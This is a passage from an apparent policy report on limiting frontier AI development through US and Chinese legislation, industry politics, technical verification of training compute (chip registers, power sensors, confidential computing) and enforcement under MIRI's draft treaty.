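| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required | Government safety standards |
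| Limits on the pace of development | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly | The regulator may impose them |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a treaty would need. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to build them, which could include compute. The Center could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that violators would face civil penalties.

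The bill is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. But the power to halt a dangerous model in an emergency would start almost immediately.

The MONITOR Act would let officials control which models the public can use, but a company could still train a model and use it privately to build the next one. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have helped the government find out which developers were training which models. It covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to register and undergo yearly audits. A treaty would need to drop the revenue test, because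 a laboratory with no customers can still train a dangerous model.

Some narrower bills would each supply one piece. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow them or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A bill from Rep. George Whitesides and colleagues would have the government track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. A much broader bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

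None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which is more support than a treaty needs.

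Courts could narrow any law Congress passed. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the Constitution protects model weights as speech. If the Constitution does protect them, a treaty's ban on publishing them would be harder to enforce in the United States than in China.

### What the industry's money achieved

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, though not how much goes to each bill. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but that covered all the issues it lobbies on.

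Election spending in 2026 was much larger, and the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation, though not equally. Super PACs are political funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Its main opponent, Public First, supports safety rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

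*Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives figures from The Intercept's analysis of both networks' campaign records. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. He lost his primary for Congress in June. AI funds then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

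The November results were poor for the AI industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the industry's largest general-election bet lost in that state, and that most of the Republicans AI funds backed also lost. In the first 12 competitive races with a result, funds from the AI and cryptocurrency industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Her totals combine the two industries, so we can't tell from them how the AI money did by itself. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says voters' anger over data centers helped Democrats in some races.

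These figures measure spending and results, not how much the spending changed the results. A fund can have an excellent record because it backs candidates in safe seats, or a poor one because it backs candidates who are behind, whatever effect its money has. Bores might have lost without the advertising, which he told The Intercept had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". Studies of lobbying on the 2009 climate bill relied on a prediction market to estimate the lobbying's effect, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI.

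A legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one primary might decide never to write an AI bill. This deterrence may be the money's largest effect, and it is the hardest to see. Miller similarly found that the threat of sanctions worked on countries that never started a weapons program. The three bills suggest that any such effect has limits. Many companies wanted a federal law that would override stricter state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did so in part, but none of the bills now does. The industry lost that provision in a year when it spent heavily, although the summer's AI incidents may explain the change better than the election money does.

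### What the companies say they want

Companies that oppose controls argue that the controls would help China. RANE, a risk consultancy, warns in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign markets. OpenAI said it did not think the government's vetting of GPT-5.6 customers should become the long-term default. An industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off.

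These are reasonable objections to rules that bind only American companies. They are weaker against a treaty that also binds Chinese ones. DuPont came to prefer an international limit on CFCs to an American one for the same reason. A company could still object that China would cheat, or that the limit would reduce its sales no matter where its rivals were based.

Rozenshtein also makes a security argument, that barring foreign staff from a model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration that approves models in advance could extract political concessions from their developers. That danger is a good reason to write the standards into law, but a weaker reason to have none, since the government pressed Anthropic and OpenAI without any standards.

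Some companies have asked for rules. Days before the order against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favoritism. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation".

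AI companies' proposals can be milder than their warnings. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A general call for pacing commits a company to little, so the text it gives legislators is better evidence of what it would accept.

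Companies that try to slow down together also face a legal risk. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

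American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition. It gives much less protection to companies that privately agree on the same limit. The lawsuit may fail, but it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep companies from coordinating on their own. A law that imposed the limit would remove most of the legal risk, so companies that really want to slow down have a reason to support such a law.

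A company may also ask for rules and then not obey them. In December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that a customer called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Whatever investigators find, the case shows how much the government depends on a seller's knowledge of its customers to enforce even its existing chip rules.

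### China's controls on its companies

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. Under the testing standard, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer. Many of the risks listed in the standard concern political content.

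This amounts to a licensing system for public services, although officials call it registration. It does not cover research or models that a company has not offered to the public in China. On paper, therefore, Beijing, like Washington, has more control over what reaches the public than over what a laboratory trains.

On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to serve foreigners through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order against Anthropic did cover such remote use. China's draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register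 exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The controls would give officials more information about Chinese AI companies but would not limit what those companies build at home.

Beijing's informal power is much greater. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion over its handling of data. Between July 2021 and April 2022 they approved no new video games for sale, which resembles an AI pause because companies could not release new products until officials resumed approvals. No Chinese company fought these decisions the way an American company could, with lawsuits, campaign money and sympathetic legislators.

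But the leadership wanted those industries restrained, whereas it wants AI to grow. A 2025 government plan aims to put AI agents and devices into use across most of the economy by 2027. The crackdowns are evidence that companies obey when Beijing insists, but they provide little evidence of whether Beijing would keep insisting if a limit hurt growth or the armed forces.

### Local governments and free models

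Local officials in China compete for investment, and their careers depend partly on economic growth. Several provinces have offered cheap electricity or subsidized computing time to attract AI companies. A national limit on large training runs would leave some of those provinces with expensive, idle data centers.

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful test because miners, like AI companies, fill buildings with specialized chips and use a lot of power. Cambridge University researchers estimated from miners' internet addresses that China's share of world mining fell to about zero that July and August, then returned to above 20% in September. Many miners had probably kept running and hidden their locations for a few months. The factories that went on making CFC-11 also broke a national ban, until foreign scientists exposed them. A frontier training run is harder to hide than a room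 of Bitcoin machines, and the few companies able to attempt one deal with Beijing directly. Local evasion would matter more if advances in software let smaller clusters reach dangerous capabilities.

Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to spread their models, and many publish the weights for anyone to download. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this with Huawei's expansion in telecommunications and argues that companies give the model away and then sell the products around it, so that customers come to depend on them. An agreement to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands would threaten that strategy. It would also have to apply before a model is published, since Beijing cannot recall a file that people have already copied around the world.

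### Which government could keep its word

China could adopt a limit faster than the United States. Its legislature's standing committee ratifies treaties and would be very unlikely to refuse one that Xi Jinping wanted, whereas a determined minority of US senators could block a treaty for years. China could probably also make its large companies comply more quickly, although the order against Anthropic shows that Washington can act within hours when it finds a law to use.

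A government that can bind its companies may still not keep its promise. An American president can leave an agreement publicly and at short notice, as happened with two climate agreements. Secrets are harder to keep for long in the United States, because employees talk to reporters, companies sue, and legislators hold hearings. If Beijing can order its companies to stop, it can also order one of them to continue in secret, and few people in China would be free to reveal it. The Soviet Union similarly ran its main germ-weapons program through a nominally civilian organization.

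China has a mixed record of keeping promises about computers. In September 2015 Xi told President Obama that China would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks on American firms, though the decline had begun about a year before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. Neither government has tried to enforce a limit on AI development, so the evidence has to come from cases like this one. It is especially hard for outsiders to judge how Beijing would treat a military laboratory that wanted an exemption.

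The two countries would therefore need different assurances from each other. China would worry mainly that the next American president might abandon the agreement, so an act of Congress would reassure it more than another presidential promise. The United States would worry more about AI work in China that it could not see, and no Chinese law would settle that concern.

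## How AI development could be monitored

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would need evidence of what the other's laboratories were doing. Most proposals for collecting this evidence start with chips, because data and algorithms are easier to copy and hide.

Advanced chip production depends on a few companies, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that wanted to produce advanced chips in secret would have to reproduce much of this supply chain.

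Large data centers are also easy to spot. Their chips use a lot of electricity and turn it into heat, so the sites need a large power supply and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The run therefore takes

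10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the site draws about 45 megawatts. The same sum gives very different results for larger and smaller runs:

| Operations | Chips for 90 days | Power | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | Very hard to conceal |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | Satellites can usually find it |
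| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Satellites are no longer reliable |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | Looks much like an ordinary commercial building |

How hard monitoring will be depends largely on the limit chosen. Of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations, one above 10²⁵, and the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence above 10²⁴. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters equivalent to as few as 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed here, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

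A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. About 7,000 chips, drawing 10 megawatts, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 13 months.

Better algorithms make monitoring harder every year because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed falls to a third each year. A capability that takes 45 megawatts today would take 15 megawatts after one year, 5 after two and less than half a megawatt after a little over four. Over the five-year halt in Plan A, the requirement would fall from 32,000 chips to about 130. A halt might slow research on algorithms, but probably would not stop it. Governments could keep the original limit and accept that it prevented less and less, or lower it regularly and extend inspections to ever smaller sites.

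### Six layers of verification

Three studies examine the options in most detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, divides verification into four questions. They are whether the declared work happened as the developer described it, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centers did any other large jobs, and whether there are data centers that nobody declared. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question its rival was worst at answering, so excellent checks on declared sites would achieve little if large undeclared ones could escape notice.

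Baker and his colleagues propose six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The system would cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

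*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. If that effort began in 2027, a verification system would be ready around 2032, three years before the halt in Plan A. That would be too late if dangerous AI systems arrived before 2032.

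The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt, published the third study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. According to MIRI, most monitoring methods need years of research, but physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, a government that does not want to wait for secure chips can send inspectors to monitor existing ones in person.

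The three studies broadly agree, but they are not independent, because Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and Oxford reports and Aaron Scher worked on both the Oxford and MIRI reports. The studies' estimates of lead times, some of which appear below, assume that governments badly want the system to work.

| Method | What it can establish | What a rival learns | Status and rough lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
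| Chip register | Who should have which chips, and where | Size and location of computing capacity | Proposed; under a year |
| Satellite and power data | Where large undeclared sites may be | Little beyond what it can observe | Exists |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are present | Layout and capacity of sites | Exists for export checks; under a year for a treaty |
| Location signals | Roughly where a working chip is | The same | Prototyped; one to four years |
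| Power sensors | Whether activity fits the declared work | Patterns of use, but not code | Tested on single chips; months to years |
| Network recorders | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Possibly secret data, without secure analysis | Proposed; months to years |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a training run happened as described | Code and weights, without a secure site | Proposed; a few years |
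| Security inside chips | What a chip ran | Only test results, if the security holds | Early versions exist; two years or more |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Whatever employees disclose | Exists in other fields; quick to start |

### Counting chips and finding sites

A register would record each new chip from the factory to the data center. This is manageable because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to MIRI's review. Each government would learn from the register where the other's computing capacity was, which could help it choose targets in a war. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they exchanged the locations of their missile bases.

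Inspectors would need to check the register against the actual chips. Suppose the owner of a site has declared 10,000 chips and secretly removed 100. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random from the register, has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits could show whether anyone had moved chips. MIRI's review estimates that governments could start counting chips within a year and set up jointly monitored gates within two.

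American export officials already have some experience of this work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections as highly effective but costly. Smugglers can still fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Besides reading labels, inspectors therefore need to test whether equipment works.

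Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a cheaper check. Officials would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Nobody has yet used this method for export controls. It would need changes for a treaty between rivals, since China might not want to hand its own chip designs to American officials.

Satellite images can help find undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an experiment by Joshua Clymer in which software classified buildings from satellite images. The software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Large data centers have distinctive cooling towers, but one with about 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

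Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which intelligence agencies could examine one by one. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and many other businesses use that much power. Both estimates also depend on nobody hiding data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though sites near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

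### Chips that report their location

A chip's response time can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fiber at roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A slow answer reveals less about the chip's location, because ordinary network traffic can delay answers from nearby chips too.

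Engineers have built a basic system for locating Nvidia's H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method gives only a chip's approximate location, and it works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network.

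Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce a location check for chips in about a year, while MIRI's review estimates two to four years. The two estimates assume different opponents. A check that makes smuggling harder could be useful for export controls, but a treaty would need one that could withstand a government with physical possession of the chips and billions of dollars to spend on extracting their secret keys.

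The Chip Security Act could be the first large test of this technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the bill in March 2026, and by November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted. The department could require location signals, but it could instead choose "periodic" audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, reasonably criticizes the audit option because the bill does not require audits to come at short notice.

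The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

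### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a chip does not show whether it is training a model or running a finished one for customers (inference). A verifier could ask each data center to list its work, then check whether that work accounts for all the computing its chips could have done.

Even a small gap in monitoring could hide a large training run. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 95% of their time, the remaining 5% is equal to 50,000 chips working full time, more than enough for the 10²⁶ training run in the earlier example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore describes outside measurements as most useful where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable.

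Power sensors are one way to make these measurements. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The software learned the pattern of permitted work, which was inference and idling, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. It had been given no examples of training, but it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

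Kimpson also describes two tests from 2026 that used examples of both training and permitted work. Accuracy was 97% and 98%, but in one test detection fell to 43% when the operator disguised training in an unfamiliar way. Software that recognizes permitted work may be harder to fool than software that looks for known violations.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off thousands of sensors at once, but a new kind of permitted work might do the same. The test used a small model and did not include an operator who adapted to the detector. If the original recording of permitted work was unreliable, the monitor could miss training without any sign of failure.

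The electrical current chips draw does not reveal a model's code, but inspectors need some access to the chips to record the pattern of current during permitted work. Network recorders could supply more detailed evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing one on the link between a data center's computers and the outside world. This could help inspectors check declared work, but not find undeclared data centers. Recorders between individual chips would show more, but companies would have to redesign some of their most advanced equipment to fit them.

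Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers could design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. That sounds plausible for a few large sites but optimistic for a whole country, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that precise monitoring might require millions of devices, one for every chip.

MIRI's review describes a simpler option that needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the volume of updates that groups must exchange to train a large model together. Engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. But it would also block some harmless uses, such as generating video, and a new training method that needed less communication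 could defeat it.

### Re-running part of the work

A more exact test is to repeat a sample of the training a developer says it did. The developer keeps copies of the model from different stages of training, along with the data and code. It gives the verifier a short digital fingerprint of each file, which reveals nothing about the contents but won't match the file if the developer later changes it. The verifier picks a stage at random, repeats the next part of the training and checks that the result is close to the next copy the developer saved.

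This can show that a declared training run happened, but it does not rule out other activity, so verifiers would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time. It also requires the files that a developer most wants to protect. MIRI's review suggests that governments might one day consider this information as sensitive as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides would build, inspect and guard. It would process each side's files and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how the two sides could divide the work for a smaller site. The verifying country would supply the computers so that it could trust the results, while the inspected country would guard the exits and limit how much information left. Nobody has built such a site for two rival powers.

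### Security built into chips

Some chips can already protect data from the people who operate them, a feature called confidential computing. Two parties encrypt their files and release them only to a program that both have examined. The chip runs the program and signs the result, so both parties know which program produced it. One government could use this to test another's model without seeing the model's weights or revealing its own test questions.

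The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. Related features could make a chip keep a reliable record of everything it runs, which would give a verifier a much clearer view than power measurements do.

But a pilot with a willing company is much easier than a treaty between rivals. Security researchers have repeatedly broken protections in commercial chips, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

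Engineers cannot repair some of these flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In its review, MIRI expects more secure chips to take at least two years to develop and more than another year to become a large part of the world's supply. An alternative is to put a simple, secure computer beside each existing chip, inside a case that reveals or resists tampering. MIRI estimates that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to install widely.

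Even a secure test may not show that a model is safe. MIRI's *Summary* of its review, published in March 2026, notes that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### Employees who might report a violation

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 712 for Gemini. An inspectorate could invite employees to report violations privately, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognize a lie. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence employees.

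If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one person reports it that year is 57% with 85 people but only 10% with ten. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because the same fear of punishment could silence everyone, especially in China.

Interviews can expose violations even if nobody wants to confess, because people who are lying may contradict one another. Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources or intercept messages without the other government's cooperation. Interviews and intelligence gathering need little new technology, but their success is hard to predict. AI could also weaken them by doing work that would otherwise require more people. These methods would help protect the technical checks too, since a state would need employees to tamper with chips.

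### Old chips and scattered training

A register that starts with new chips would miss those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, an American research group, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, but Epoch had not identified their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, though around a million might remain unaccounted for. Those chips could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time, if someone could bring them together and power them.

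Governments would have to declare their existing chips when they joined a treaty, and inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records. If all new chips were registered, the stock of undeclared chips could not grow, but it might last a long time. In one American fleet of 1,056 advanced chips, only about 0.45% a year needed replacement. A treaty could therefore begin with a serious gap in its records that closed slowly.

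Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. The 10²⁶ run could use 32 data centers with 1,000 chips each, and each site would draw only about 1.4 megawatts. Advances in distributed training would make satellite images much less useful, which is why MIRI's review recommends tracking chips instead of buildings. A registry would still list the chips wherever they are, and slow connections between groups of chips could make joint training impractical.

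Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training spread across many sites will become almost as efficient as training at one site. They still think verification could work, but it would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. That would require more inspectors, and more companies would object to them.

### What a limit on training would miss

A model can become dangerous after its main training if companies improve it with further, smaller rounds of training or run many copies at once. A limit on training would not prevent this, and the slow connections that MIRI's review describes would leave many uses unrestricted by design.

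Verifiers could apply some of the same methods to inference, such as re-running a sample of a model's answers or checking that its owner had used only an approved version. MIRI's review also suggests keeping model weights in a small number of secure data centers, where inspectors could watch how companies used them. This would suit a company that serves customers from its own computers, but not one that publishes its weights, as many Chinese developers do.

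Large-scale use would be easier to monitor than small-scale use. If a few copies of a model were enough to help someone build a weapon, their power use could be too small to distinguish from measurement error. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that only network recorders and security features inside chips might be precise enough to detect such use.

Theft causes a similar problem. Someone who steals a finished model does not need the 32,000 chips that trained it, so enforcing a limit on training would not reveal the theft. Better security can make theft harder, and monitoring the traffic leaving a data center might catch a large transfer in time. Once a copy has been stolen, governments can only try to control the chips that could run it. Inspectors should have as little access to the weights as their work allows, because a thief could get the weights through anyone who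 has access.

Research on algorithms is the hardest activity to monitor. A small team with a few hundred chips might discover how to train a powerful model much more cheaply, and its electricity use might look normal. The 2025 draft agreement would restrict such research directly. MIRI's review estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, so governments could try to check where these people work. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would miss talented newcomers.

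*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that verification probably cannot permanently prevent a given capability from spreading, but could delay the spread while governments learn what new systems can do and prepare defenses. Limits on chip production might extend the delay, at considerable cost.

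## What would happen to a violator

Monitoring can reveal a secret training run, but someone then has to stop it. The most detailed plan for stopping one is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its penalties range from sanctions to military strikes on data centers. The draft is meant for governments that already fear superintelligence could cause human extinction.

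### What the draft forbids

The United States and China would lead the agreement and form an Executive Council to govern it. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement would therefore need almost every country to join. Only members could buy and use AI chips, and they would do so under supervision.

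| Compute used for training, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

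Within 120 days, governments would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site, though companies could still own the chips. The draft would also limit research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or that would improve AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research the coalition prohibited. Scientists could still develop AI for specific uses such as drug discovery.

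### One suspected data center

Suppose that American satellites find an unexplained building with a large power supply in a smaller member country, and analysts think it holds 10,000 undeclared H100s. Under MIRI's draft, the case would go through these steps:

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the accused government | Any member | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
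| Order for a challenge inspection | The United States and China, by consensus | No deadline |
| Entry to the site | The accused government must allow it | 24 hours |
| Finding of a violation | The United States and China, by consensus | No deadline |
| Sanctions | The Council can call for them, and governments impose them | No deadline |
| Sabotage or military attack | Any member with "credible evidence" | Immediate in an emergency, otherwise after milder measures |

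If the government took all the time it was allowed, inspectors would enter about six days after the complaint, plus however long Washington and Beijing took to agree. While the inspectors waited, officials from other members could watch the site and search anyone leaving it.

By MIRI's figures, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, so the site could break the limit before its government had to acknowledge the complaint. Breakout could take much longer. At the same speed, the site would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁶ operations and more than three years to reach 10²⁷. If a dangerous system required 10²⁶, inspectors who arrived in the first few weeks would be in time. A site with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ in 12 days, though it would be much harder to hide. Better algorithms would also shorten the time available, which is one reason for the limits on research.

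The draft treats any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so if the inspectors found such a run, nobody would have to prove what it was for. The Council could require closer monitoring, make the violator give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

Members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in an emergency. They could then hack the site, seize its chips or bomb it. A member that attacked would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

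The draft bases this power on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would doubt that training a model counts as one. Members could agree to accept such strikes, but the draft also allows strikes on countries that never joined.

### If the suspect is the United States or China

If the site were in China, the Council could not order an inspection without China's consent. The Council acts by consensus, and nothing in the draft stops an accused member from voting. China could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States would have the same protection.

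*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A simple majority could order an inspection, so China and the United States could each be outvoted. That makes the rule fairer but harder for either country to accept. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have lost its veto over punishment.

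MIRI's draft offers the United States and China a different safeguard. Each would gather its own intelligence and receive everything the coalition's inspectors learned. Each could also attack a site without the Council's approval. In effect, China could veto an inspection of its own data center but not an American strike on it. The Council would review the strike afterward, but the United States could block a finding against itself.

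A refusal to allow an inspection would itself be informative, and could lead the other side to resume its own development. But a government that wanted to preserve the agreement would have few options between sanctions and attacking a nuclear-armed state, which makes this the weakest part of the draft for the two countries that matter most.

### Acting on ambiguous evidence

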